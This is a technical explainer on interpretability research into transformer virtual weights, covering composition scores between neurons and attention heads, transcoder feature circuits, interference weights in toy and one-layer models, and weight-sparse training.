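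The count of pairs also doesn't show how many separate connections exist. If 375 neurons all wrote along roughly one direction and 376 later neurons read along it, they would account for all 140,927 pairs. This is an extreme case, but Gurnee and colleagues did find many near-duplicates among GPT-2's universal neurons, including 105 that respond to the token at the beginning of the text.

Wang also checked whether aligned neurons are active together. For the 2,066 pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5, activations on ordinary text had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. The most strongly connected neurons therefore tend to vary together, but a correlation of 0.31 means that one neuron's activation accounts for only about 10% of the variance in the other's. The comparison also left out the other 138,861 pairs with a cosine above 0.2.

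The correlation also doesn't show that one neuron drives the other, since both could respond to the same word in the text. A useful check would be whether a pair's cosine and correlation have the same sign, but this requires keeping the signs of both.

Strong pairs make up a much smaller share of the total in larger models. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia has 1,837 pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 among 133 billion candidates, a rate about 240 times lower than in GPT-2 small. But the fixed cutoff is stricter in a wider residual stream, so neurons in larger models don't necessarily depend less on one another.

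### Do late neurons read the input?

The composition score also applies to the embedding matrix. For a neuron, it amounts to summing the squared scores in the vocabulary projection W_E r and dividing by the sizes of W_E and r. It therefore measures how strongly the neuron reads along the directions that token vectors use most.

In GPT-2 small, these scores rise with depth. Wang subtracted the share of neurons scoring well below chance from the share scoring well above it. The difference was 8 percentage points in layer 0 and 88 in layer 11, the last layer.

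The late layers' high scores seem more likely to come from neurons that read the model's developing prediction than from neurons that read the input tokens. GPT-2 ties its embedding and unembedding matrices, so both kinds of neuron get high scores, and the scores alone can't distinguish them. But it would be surprising if the last layer were the one most concerned with the input tokens, since McDougall and colleagues, as described earlier, could subtract the current token's embedding just after GPT-2 small's first MLP without raising the loss. In a model with separate matrices, such as Pythia, one could score the read vectors against each matrix and compare.

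Wang also treats these scores more cautiously than the others. Token vectors are concentrated along some directions of the residual stream, so comparing them with a random baseline spread evenly across all directions makes the results look more significant than they are.

### Groups of attention heads

Unlike most pairs of neurons, most pairs of heads have scores that differ from chance. For key composition in GPT-2 small, 55% of pairs score at least two standard deviations above chance and 34% at least two below. In a randomly initialized model, only about 2% score that far above chance and about 2% that far below. A score far below chance means that the later head reads mainly along directions that the earlier one hardly uses. Such scores are especially common in value composition, where 65% of GPT-2 small's pairs score well below chance and 25% well above.

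By step 1,000 of training, 61% of key-composition pairs in the smallest Pythia model scored well above chance and almost none scored well below it. The low scores developed mostly later and made up 27% of the pairs by the end of training. The model therefore seems to learn low scores, but nobody has explained why they are so common in value composition.

Because so many pairs are far from chance, Wang looked for exceptional connections by comparing each head pair with other pairs of the same kind and the same distance in layers. This left 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections in GPT-2 small. A standard clustering algorithm then sorted most of the heads into five groups. One group, with 30 heads, contained all five heads that behave most like induction heads. The best-known previous-token head, number 11 in layer 4, had the highest key-composition score with each of those five.

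To test the group, Wang gave GPT-2 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. GPT-2 can't predict the first block, but it can predict the second by copying, which lowers its loss by 12.4 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Wang then fixed the output of each head in the group at its average value, which removes the part that depends on the input.

This removed 94.7% of the benefit from copying. Doing the same to five random sets of 30 heads, with the same number in each layer, removed a median of 1.9%. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%, and the other 25 heads in the group for 72.9%. These add up to more than 100%, so the heads are partly redundant. Selecting heads by their weights evidently found some that matter for copying but that the usual behavioural test misses.

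This is good causal evidence for the group, but not for the individual virtual weights. Fixing a head's output removes everything it does, including its effects on heads outside the group and on the logits. To test a connection, one has to remove only what the earlier head contributes to the later head's input.

The results are also less clear in some other models. GPT-2 medium resembles GPT-2 small, with 93.4% for the group and 2.0% for controls, but in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, the group contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, too many for a precise prediction. Removing random heads from GPT-Neo destroyed 63.5% to 97.1% of the copying benefit, so we can't learn much from that model.

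Wang also used the scores to find directions that many heads share. The method sums each direction's squared scores with every head's matrices and with the model's token and position matrices, takes the ten directions with the highest totals, and picks the two that carry the most position information relative to token information. Deleting these two directions from the stream at every layer destroyed 82% to 96% of the copying benefit in six models, while deleting two random directions destroyed at most 3%. But the two directions are not specific to copying, since deleting them also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats. Even a rise of 1.3 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token less than a third of its former probability.

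### Narrow channels that the score misses

Two years earlier, *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) had much less success with the raw composition score. The paper tested it on attention heads in GPT-2 small whose connections other researchers had established by experiment. These heads help the model complete sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with *Mary*. A duplicate-token head detects that *John* has appeared twice. Inhibition heads read this signal and make a mover head attend less to *John*, so that it copies *Mary* instead. Connected pairs in this chain didn't reliably score higher than random pairs.

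A real connection can barely raise the composition score, because C² is an average over pairs of directions. Each head in GPT-2 small reads and writes in up to 64 directions. Suppose two heads use 64 directions each, all equally strong, and exactly one direction that the first head writes matches one that the second reads. The match is only one of the 4,096 pairs in the average. If the other directions are random, it raises the composition score from about 0.036 to about 0.039.

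This is still about 8 standard deviations above chance by Wang's measure. But the matching pair would not stand out, because the median among GPT-2 small's head pairs that score well above chance is 15 to 18 standard deviations, depending on the type of composition.

Merullo and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition to split each head's W_OV into 64 components, each of which writes along a single direction, and scored the components separately. In the example, the matching component alone would score 0.125, more than three times the chance level. In the real model, one component of each inhibition head also stood out. The top component in head 6 of layer 8 scored five standard deviations above that head's average. The duplicate-token head used two components.

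When Merullo and colleagues removed the best-scoring component from a single inhibition head, the mover head's preference for *Mary* generally fell by 7% to 14%, although the removal made little difference for one of the four heads. When they instead kept only the best-scoring component in each inhibition head and removed the other 63, the preference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3, where 1 would mean that all of the mover head's attention goes to *Mary*. When they kept only the component with the largest singular value in each head, it fell to 0.04. So the strongest direction that a head writes is not necessarily the one that a particular later head uses.

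They then replaced an inhibition head's output with a vector along its best component and varied the vector's length and sign. The sign determined whether the mover head avoided the first or the second name, whatever the names were. The component carries a signal about position, which a vocabulary projection would be unlikely to reveal.

The same channel affects how well the model recalls items from a list. Merullo and colleagues had GPT-2 small name the one item missing from a repeated shopping list. With three items, its accuracy rose from 64% to 86% when they set three of the inhibition components to values suited to the position of the correct answer. Choosing those values requires knowing the answer, so this isn't a practical way to improve the model, but it confirms that the mover head uses the signal.

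Splitting heads into components doesn't always help. Merullo and colleagues found no component that stood out in the connection between the previous-token head in layer 4 and an induction head in layer 5, but Wang found that the same previous-token head had the highest whole-matrix score with that induction head. The connection may be spread over many directions, so that it shows up in the score for the whole head but not in the score for any one component. It would make sense to compute both.

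Rotary position embeddings, which many recent models use, also complicate query and key composition, though not value composition. They rotate queries and keys relative to each other by an amount that depends on the distance between the two tokens, so no single matrix W_QK applies at every distance. Merullo and colleagues consider query and key scores impossible to calculate properly in such models. Wang's scores for Pythia use W_QK without the rotation, which is exact only when a token attends to itself.

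The hardest use of the scores is finding unknown connections. Starting from one known inhibition component, Merullo and colleagues recovered much of the known chain from weights alone. They also searched for other heads with a strong connection to the mover head, and a component of head 3 in layer 8 scored highest. This head attends to plausible continuations. For example, it attends to *pork* earlier in the text after "I am eating", but hardly attends to it after "I am drinking".

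If the connection worked as expected from its score, adding the component's direction to the stream should make the mover head attend to the same words. On average, its attention to them rose only from 9% to 12%, and the effect varied a lot between examples. The test design explains some of this, because the two heads may need to attend to different words of a phrase. Still, the effect was weak and inconsistent even for the highest-scoring connection in the search, so a score like this is better for choosing what to test next than for measuring importance.

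### Neurons that control attention heads

Wang's only experiment on neurons ranked those in GPT-2 small by their combined connection scores with the five induction heads, then fixed the outputs of the top ones at their averages. The top 100 neurons accounted for less than 1% of the benefit from copying. The top 1,000 accounted for 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. In the smallest Pythia, the top 1,000 accounted for 37.1% and random neurons for 5.1%, but the loss on ordinary text also rose by 1.42 nats. The ranking finds neurons that matter, but their influence is spread over hundreds of them.

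Wang didn't remove the connection between any two neurons, so none of the 140,927 aligned pairs has been tested causally. Wang describes the map as showing potential connections, not what passes through them on a given text.

Gurnee and colleagues tested individual connections from neurons to attention heads in GPT-2 medium. Heads often put almost all their attention on the token that marks the beginning of the text. A head's attention adds up to 1, so this leaves little for the other tokens. The vector the head copies from the beginning token is also usually very short, and in the median head it is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. A head that attends mostly to the beginning token therefore has little effect.

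A neuron can operate this switch by changing the head's query. The beginning token comes first and can attend only to itself, so its key, k_BOS, is the same for every text. For a neuron with write vector w (scaled to length 1) and a head with query matrix W_Q, Gurnee and colleagues calculated

h = (W_Q w) · k_BOS

This is a virtual weight for query composition with one particular key. An active neuron with positive h raises the head's score for the beginning token and tends to turn the head off, while one with negative h tends to turn it on. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the beginning token and one other token. If a neuron raises the beginning token's final attention score by 3 and leaves the other unchanged, the odds become e³, or about 20 to 1, in favor of the beginning token. The other token's share drops to about 5%, and most of the head's output disappears.

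Gurnee and colleagues took neuron 3594, which has the highest h in layer 4 for head 0 in layer 5. They subtracted its contribution from that head's input and left the rest of the model unchanged. When the neuron had been active, this lowered the head's attention to the beginning token and made the head's output larger, as expected from the weights. They give five more examples of neurons that turn heads on or off.

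This experiment removes exactly the connection that the virtual weight describes, so it is much better evidence than a correlation. But it is a favourable case, because layer 5's heads read the stream immediately after layer 4's MLP writes to it, so no other layer can interfere, and because the neuron scored highest in its layer.

The score h is only a rule of thumb even here, because the neuron changes the head's query, which affects the attention score of every token. If the neuron also raised all the other scores by 3, the softmax would cancel the change and the head would stay on. Whether the neuron turns the head off depends on how much it changes the beginning token's score relative to the other tokens' scores, and the other tokens' keys vary from text to text.

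## Virtual weights between features, and the interference in them

A virtual weight between two neurons is hard to interpret if either neuron mixes several concepts, because the connection could involve any of them. Many researchers therefore compute virtual weights between features instead, usually those of a transcoder, a wide, sparse network that approximates an MLP. This removes some of the mixing. But the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so many connections between features exist only because the features' directions overlap.

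### Connecting transcoder features

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed the method. Their transcoders have 32 times as many features as the stream has dimensions, which comes to 24,576 per layer in GPT-2 small. Each feature works like a plain ReLU neuron, with a read vector r, a write vector w and an activation z. Training minimizes

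(squared distance between the MLP's output and the transcoder's) + λ × (sum of all activations z)

The second term keeps most features inactive on any given token. As with neurons, feature i's contribution to a feature j in a later layer is the product of an activation z_i, which depends on the text, and a virtual weight w_i · r_j, which doesn't.

Sparse autoencoder features don't allow this separation. Connecting a feature before an MLP to one after it means going through the MLP, and how strongly the MLP passes a change along depends on which of its neurons are active. An experiment on a single text might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but it wouldn't show whether English surnames do the same, or whether the Polish feature sometimes has no effect. With a transcoder in place of the MLP, the direct connection is the same on every text.

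Dunefsky and colleagues still had to run the model for some of the analysis. For paths through an attention head, they treated the attention pattern on a given text as fixed. They also estimated the LayerNorm scale on each text by comparing the length of the stream vector before and after normalization.

To test the method, Dunefsky and colleagues picked random features from layer 8 of GPT-2 small and tried to work out what each one detects without reading any text that activates it. They could use the weights and see which features were active at numbered positions in hidden texts. For one layer-6 feature that contributed to feature 355, the strongest virtual weights from layer 0 came from two semicolon features. For another contributing feature, the strongest connections came from features for Eastern European and English surnames. Other contributing features detected years and an opening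 parenthesis. The researchers guessed that feature 355 responds to semicolons in citations, and the texts confirmed it, with examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". They used the weights to interpret the contributing features, but only after the activations had narrowed thousands of candidates to a handful.

The same study examined how GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. Dunefsky and colleagues took the layer-10 features whose activations varied most across such prompts and traced their virtual weights back through an attention head that was active in this task. The layer-0 features with the strongest connections had two-digit numbers among their top tokens, although only 100 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers. This suggests that large virtual weights can identify a real connection, at least when researchers have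 first used data to choose the features and the head.

Without such a selection, one would have to examine about 40 billion virtual weights between transcoder features in different layers of GPT-2 small, 64 times as many as between its neurons.

### Why features interfere

Suppose three features share a two-dimensional stream, with write vectors (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), 120 degrees apart. A later layer has three readers along the same directions, and the computation only requires each feature to activate its own reader. The virtual weight from each feature to its own reader is 1. The other six virtual weights are −0.5 and serve no purpose, but no arrangement of three directions in a plane would make all six zero.

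These extra weights are often harmless. If only the first feature is active, with an activation of 1, the readers receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns the two negative inputs into zero. But if the first two features are both active at 1, their readers receive only 0.5 each. The harm from sharing dimensions therefore depends on how often features are active together.

For n features of length 1 in d dimensions, each with a reader along its own direction, the average square of the unwanted virtual weights is at least

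(n − d) / (d (n − 1))

With three features in two dimensions, this is 0.25, so the typical unwanted weight has a size of 0.5, as in the example. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the typical size is about 0.2. With 24,576 features in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, it is about 0.036, roughly the same as for random directions. That is small compared with 1, but each feature has 24,575 of these weights.

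### A toy model of interference

In July 2025, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied these unwanted connections in a network small enough to know what the right weights are. The network compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then tries to recover them:

h = W x

y = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

The matrix U = Wᵀ W contains 10,000 virtual weights from the features in x to those in y. Because the task is to copy each feature, only the 100 weights on the diagonal are needed. Each feature is active in 2% of inputs, so an input has two active features on average.

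The note gives two main definitions of interference. Under the first, the observed weights are the sum of ideal weights and interference:

U_observed = U_ideal + U_interference

The ideal weights are roughly those the model would learn if it had room for a separate connection between every pair of features. The second definition classifies each weight U_ij by how the loss changes when that weight alone is set to zero. The weight is real if the loss rises, and interference if the loss falls or stays the same.

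The two definitions can give different results. Suppose a feature's copying weight should be 1 but is only 0.7 because of the compression. By the first definition, the missing 0.3 is interference, but by the second, the whole weight is real because removing it would make the model worse. Both definitions are impractical for large models, since the first requires storing and training a matrix with an entry for every pair of features, and the second requires a separate loss measurement for each entry.

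Olah and colleagues trained the toy model twice from different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. Ignoring small weights removes the interference only when real and interference weights differ this clearly in size. In an earlier study of a one-layer language model, a feature for base64 code had real and interference weights of similar size.

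To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues built a second toy model, which compresses 128 features into 16 dimensions. It has to compute a function of its input, ReLU(A x + v), rather than copy it. A is a random matrix with mostly zero entries, and v is a constant. Many of the model's interference weights are as large as its real ones. They had to search for settings that worked, and the full pattern didn't last when they trained the model to convergence. The toy model therefore shows that real and interference weights can overlap in size, but not how often they do. They call their results very preliminary.

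Another experiment in the note used two groups of 100 features, where the two groups are never active together. The virtual weights between the groups varied more than those within each group, and some were very large and negative. This makes sense because overlap between features that are never active together doesn't increase the model's loss, so training doesn't keep it small. Someone who looks at the largest weights first could therefore find mostly connections that the model never uses.

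Interference weights are still part of what the model computes, and one hypothesis is that they contribute to adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues think it's probably safe to ignore interference weights when studying a model's alignment, but are not fully convinced.

### One layer, 331 million virtual weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a transformer trained on real text. Their model has one layer, with four attention heads, 1,024 neurons and a 256-dimensional residual stream. It has no normalization, so its virtual weights are exact. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and kept the difference between their outputs as a separate error term.

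The model has 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, which makes 5,120 possible inputs. Writing out every connection separately gives six families of virtual weights.

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to logit | 21.0 million |
| Input to logit through an attention head | 83.9 million |
| Input to feature | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature through an attention head | 83.9 million |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 million |
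| Pair of inputs in a head's attention scores | 104.9 million |

There are about 331 million virtual weights in total, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original model. The transcoder features are all in one layer, so none of these weights connects two features. A one-layer model also can't show what later layers do to information from earlier ones. But the weights from tokens to logits don't involve the transcoder, so interference among them can't come from badly chosen features.

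Turner and colleagues give each virtual weight two scores. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a)

Here a lists how much the weight adds to each logit, and Var_p is the variance of those amounts, weighted by the probabilities p that the model gives to the tokens. The result estimates, in nats, how far the predictions would move without the weight. If a weight w connects a source with activation s to the logit of a single token j, the formula becomes

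effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p_j (1 − p_j)

Suppose the virtual weight w is 2 and the source is a token, so s is 1 wherever that token is present. If the model gives the target token a probability of 0.5, the effect at that position is ½ × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. If the rest of the model makes the target token very unlikely, with a probability of only 0.0001, the same virtual weight has an effect of about 0.0002, which is 2,500 times smaller.

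Helpfulness measures whether the change is for the better. It is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight, and for a weight to a single logit it is

helpfulness = average of [log(1 − p_j (1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if j is the correct next token]

If w = 2 again and token j has a probability of 0.5 with the weight in place, removing the weight lowers that probability to about 12%. This raises the loss by about 1.43 nats when j is the correct token and lowers it by about 0.57 nats when j is wrong, so the weight helps on average if j is correct more than about 28% of the time. A single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and it can take a billion tokens of text to determine whether it helps on average.

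### A large weight that only does harm

The model can complete the word *ACETYLCHOLINE*, which appears in the titles of academic papers in its training data. After the token *IN*, it has to predict *E*. Of the three paths to the logits, the direct path from the current token and position scores *Mrs* highest, the attention path scores *ely* highest, and the MLP path scores *ATION* highest. But all three give *E* a fairly high score, so its total score is high.

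The largest direct virtual weight from *IN* to the logits is the one to *utions*, a token that never follows *IN* in the training set. In the formula for helpfulness, the second term is therefore always zero and the first is always negative, so the weight can only make the predictions worse. If the model had a separate parameter for each pair of tokens, nothing in training would make this weight large. The large weight presumably exists because thousands of token vectors share 256 dimensions.

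This weight does little damage, because other paths lower the score of *utions* enough that its probability stays small. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from *IN*. Ranking the weights by effectiveness puts *T* first and *E* second, followed by other plausible endings in capital letters.

This is the clearest evidence that a large virtual weight can be pure interference, because the researchers measured its effect on the loss instead of judging whether the connection looked sensible. However, they trained the model on only about 98 million tokens and stopped while its loss was still falling. Further training might have removed some of the harmful weights, though Olah and colleagues also found interference in toy models trained to convergence.

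### When the largest weights are right

Large virtual weights aren't always misleading. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights to the logits are for the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters (the model has a small vocabulary, so it must build most characters from several bytes). Its most negative weights suppress pieces of European words, such as *European* and *fran*. These large weights are helpful, and ranking them by effectiveness hardly changes the list.

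Ranking weights by effectiveness only partly helps with a feature for the ends of French and other European words. The feature's largest weights point to tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective and harmful. The ranking moves them down the list, but some harmful weights remain near the top among the helpful ones, because effectiveness measures the size of a weight's effect and not whether it helps or harms.

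The hardest case is a feature that is active on line breaks in computer code, especially in repeated declarations. Its largest positive virtual weights come from positions in the text, so judging by the weights, it seems to detect positions. The weight from the line break token is positive but small, and the weights from other whitespace tokens are strongly negative.

The largest virtual weights, those from position, are misleading here. Position information also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant input of at most about 30% of what the feature needs to become active. The input that activates it comes from attention to tokens typical of code. Whitespace tokens receive about as much of this input as line breaks do, but their negative weights raise the amount the feature needs, so it stays off or only weakly active. The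 most useful direct weights are those from the line break and whitespace tokens.

### How many weights can one throw away?

If most virtual weights are interference, removing them might leave a small set of connections that people can read. Turner and colleagues removed weights starting with the least effective and measured the loss on new text. The original model's loss was 3.38 nats. Removing 45% of the weights raised it by only about 0.0001 nats, removing 70% by about 0.01, and removing 85% by 0.07. Ordering the weights by raw size instead gave much worse results, except among the negative weights from features to logits.

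But 15% of 331 million is still about 50 million weights for a one-layer model. Keeping only 1%, about as many weights as the original model has parameters, badly hurt performance.

Turner and colleagues then asked whether a better way of ranking weights could do much more. They measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly sampled virtual weights. On average, 47.6% were helpful, about 13% had no effect, and the remaining 40% or so were slightly harmful. The 47.6% figure means little by itself, because a weight with no real effect would come out positive about half the time by chance. But even when they counted only weights whose confidence interval excluded zero, tens of percent were helpful, so a perfect filter that kept every helpful weight would leave tens of millions of them.

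In the sample, the total benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total damage from the harmful ones. The most effective weights are overwhelmingly helpful, and in each of the six families the most effective helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Interference is therefore more of a problem for people reading the weights than for the model.

A less strict goal is more promising, because about 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% account for 99%. The 2.4% amount to roughly 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the model, which might be acceptable if each weight had a clear meaning. But these figures come from removing weights one at a time, and removing many together can have a different effect.

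Turner and colleagues conclude that filtering alone won't produce a sparse, readable model, because the model isn't sparse when described in terms of individual tokens and these features, though it could be under a different description. If the model has a general rule that tokens which end a word lead to tokens which begin one, describing the rule token by token takes many thousands of virtual weights, one for each pair. With a feature for each group of tokens, it would take only one weight. The transcoder also had several polysemantic features, which a better one might split. The conclusion seems right for this set of features, but nobody has yet found a better description, so it's unclear how much sparser the model could become.

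### Weighting by activation

Since helpfulness is too expensive for large models, researchers use cheaper scores that combine virtual weights with data. In their 2025 work on tracing circuits in Claude models, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used two scores based on how often features are active together. For a virtual weight V from feature i to feature j, they are

ERA = V × average of (z_i where j is active, otherwise 0)

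TWERA = V × (average of z_i z_j) / (average of z_j)

Expected residual attribution (ERA) is a method adapted from Dunefsky and colleagues. Its target-weighted version, TWERA, gives more weight to texts where the later feature is strongly active.

Suppose feature j is active on 1% of tokens, always at the same strength. One earlier feature has a virtual weight of 2 to j but is never active at the same time, so its ERA and TWERA are both 0. Another has a virtual weight of only 0.5 but an activation of 1 whenever j is active, so its ERA is 0.005 and its TWERA is 0.5. Both scores correctly rank the second connection higher, but the rarity of feature j lowers only the ERA. Claude 3.5 Haiku has many virtual weights like the first, connecting features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

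These scores can miss inhibition. If an earlier feature always keeps a later one inactive, the two are never active together, so both scores are 0 even though the connection is suppressing the later feature. For weights that lead to features, Turner and colleagues avoid this by recalculating the later feature's activation without the weight, which shows when the feature would have been active.

Weighting by activation also gives up the main advantage of reading weights, which is that the result doesn't depend on a choice of text. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (*Circuit Insights*, 2025) point out that TWERA values often differ widely from the raw virtual weights, which makes the method sensitive to the dataset.

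Olah and colleagues compared four guides to the real weights in a toy model that take little compute: raw size, the average effect of the weight, a target-weighted version of that average, and how often the weight has an effect. The results were much more promising when they measured the selected weights' share of the total benefit rather than how many of the real weights were selected. Measuring benefit is sensible because losing one important connection is worse than losing many trivial ones. In the one-layer model, effectiveness gave similar results to a version of expected attribution. Turner and colleagues therefore think refining such scores further matters less than finding better features.

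### WeightLens

Golimblevskaia and colleagues use virtual weights for a more modest purpose. Instead of mapping the whole model, their method WeightLens looks for tokens that reliably activate a given transcoder feature. It starts with the earliest layer and has three steps:

1. Multiply the feature's read vector by W_E and keep the tokens with unusually high scores. The cutoff is 4 standard deviations from the mean for GPT-2 small, and 4.5 for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.
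2. Compute the virtual weights from all features in earlier layers, keep those more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, and add the tokens that describe those features.
3. Run the model on each candidate token and keep only the tokens that activate the feature.

The second step lets in a lot of noise. In a layer with 16,000 features, about 22 would exceed the cutoff by chance if the virtual weights followed a normal distribution, and a real model has many earlier layers. Nor can interference be identified by the size of a weight, as the *utions* example shows. The third step protects the descriptions from these errors by running the model. WeightLens therefore doesn't rely on weights alone, though it needs no dataset and no language model to write descriptions.

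One can also add tokens from the projection of the feature's write vector. Golimblevskaia and colleagues make this optional because these tokens may be noisy and the method has no equivalent of the third step to check them.

They tested about 250 features per layer. WeightLens descriptions were generally as good as or better than descriptions based on activating texts for writing new texts that activate the feature and for separating those texts from random ones. They did worse on purity, which measures whether the feature is also active on texts that don't fit its description. This would be expected if many features respond to particular tokens but also to contexts that the method can't find.

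WeightLens produced a description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. Its good scores apply to features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. For the other features, descriptions based on activating texts also tended to be poor, so those features may be hard for every method to describe. Coverage was high in the early layers and fell in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. It was worst in layer 12 of Gemma, where most features respond to very specific patterns that depend on context. Only about six features in that layer are active on a typical token, so having few active features doesn't make a layer easy to read from weights.

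For features like these, Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed a companion method that traces which earlier tokens activated the feature through attention heads and which later tokens it promoted. One layer-21 feature is active on *on* and some verbs, but it mainly makes the model write phrases such as "the basis of". The method requires running the model on text, and its results depend on the text chosen.

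### Training models with fewer weights

A more radical remedy is to force most of a model's weights to be exactly zero during training, as *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) does. To find the circuit that performs a simple task, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance on the task. The remaining circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with a similar loss. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

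But sparser models are less capable at a given size, and a small circuit isn't necessarily the one the model uses. According to Turner and colleagues, Drori repeated the method and found that the resulting circuits, though small and easy to interpret, can be unfaithful to the model's computation. A search for the smallest set of weights that still performs a task can find a set that performs it differently from the full model. Drori therefore warns against judging these methods only by circuit size and loss.

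Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has a describable role across all the text a model is trained on, rather than in a chosen task. The weights they studied are ordinary entries in the MLP matrices, not virtual weights. They set a weight to zero, found the positions where the predictions changed most, and had a language model propose rules for when the weight matters, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark". To pass, a rule had to apply to no more than half of all positions. Restoring the weight only at those positions had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss, and restoring it only at the other positions had to recover at most 25%. The rule also had to work reliably on ten new samples of text.

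| Model | Weights that are zero | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on Python code | About 99% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model trained on stories | About 98% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model trained on stories | Not forced to zero | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | Not forced to zero | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the fairest because they have the same architecture. The sparse one has about six times the share of interpretable weights. Part of the difference may be that single weights in dense models rarely affect the loss much, which makes any rule for them hard to confirm. Even in the best sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no short description that holds up on new text. However, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim require each weight to have one simple role, so a weight with two clear roles could fail their test.

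Sparse training also doesn't explain the dense models that people already use. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* proposes connecting sparse and dense models with "bridges", linear maps that convert the stream of one model into that of the other. The researchers train the sparse model and the bridges together so that a mix of layers from both models still predicts well. But good predictions don't guarantee that the two models compute them in the same way. To test that, one would still have to change a direction in the sparse model, carry the change across the bridge, and check that the dense model responds as the sparse circuit predicts.

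## How later layers re-encode or erase what a neuron wrote

William_S objected to comparing weights across layers, arguing that each layer uses its own basis for the residual stream, so different layers store the same information along different directions.

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) argues the opposite, that whatever a component writes stays in the stream in the same coordinates because layers only add to it. If so, the virtual weight r · w correctly gives the direct effect, up to normalization, however many layers apart the two components are. Some work relies on both ideas. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) cites the tuned lens's explanation that the logit lens fails in middle layers because the basis is rotated, and also gives the additive stream as the reason logits can be credited to single components.

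The two positions are compatible, because the objection concerns total effects and the reply concerns direct ones.

### An example with one layer in between

For example, consider a two-dimensional stream without normalization, where e1 = (1, 0) and e2 = (0, 1). An early neuron writes e1. A middle layer detects e1 and adds e2 − e1 = (−1, 1), so the stream becomes e2. Two later neurons read the result, one along e1 and the other along e2.

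| Later neuron | Virtual weight with the early neuron | Contribution through the middle layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads along e1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Reads along e2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The virtual weights are correct, since the early neuron's (1, 0) is still one of the terms in the sum. But using them to predict which later neuron receives the signal gives the wrong answer, because all of it reaches the neuron with a virtual weight of 0 and none reaches the one with a virtual weight of 1.

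The middle layer's contributions are also products of virtual weights. The middle layer reads along e1, so its virtual weight with the early neuron is 1. It writes e2 − e1, which has virtual weights of −1 and 1 with the later neurons. The weights therefore give the right answer as long as one includes the middle layer.

The virtual weights would be wrong in different ways if the middle layer responded differently. If it added only −e1, it would erase the signal, and neither later neuron would receive it. If it added only e2, it would copy the signal, and both would receive it. The virtual weight for the neuron that reads e1 would then be right, but the weight of 0 for the other neuron would still be wrong.

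### The virtual weight as the first term of a series

To generalize the example, let F_k(x) be everything that layer k adds to the stream x, including the effect of its normalization:

x_(k+1) = x_k + F_k(x_k)

Adding a small vector δ to the stream before layer k changes the layer's output by approximately D_k δ. The matrix D_k is the layer's derivative, which gives the change in each output dimension for a small change in each input dimension. After the layer, the stream differs by approximately δ + D_k δ, or (I + D_k) δ, where I is the identity matrix.

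Suppose a layer-5 neuron writes w and a component reads along r at the start of layer 20. The change passes through layers 6 to 19, so the matrices multiply:

J = (I + D_19) (I + D_18) … (I + D_6)

The total effect on the reader's input, per unit of the neuron's activation, is r · Jw. Multiplying out the brackets gives

r · Jw = r · w + Σ r · D_k w + Σ r · D_k D_j w + …

The first term is the virtual weight. The next sum contains the responses of single layers, the one after it contains chains in which layer k responds to the output of an earlier layer j, and so on. With 14 layers in between, there are 2^14 = 16,384 terms, including the virtual weight.

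For an MLP of plain neurons, one can write the single-layer response in terms of weights. If the normalization scale s stays fixed,

r · D w = (1/s) Σ g′_i (r · w_i) (r_i · w)

The sum runs over the neurons in the layer, and g′_i is the slope of the activation function at neuron i's current input. For ReLU, the slope is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it isn't. Each term multiplies two virtual weights, and the text determines whether the term counts, so r · Jw depends on the text, unlike r · w.

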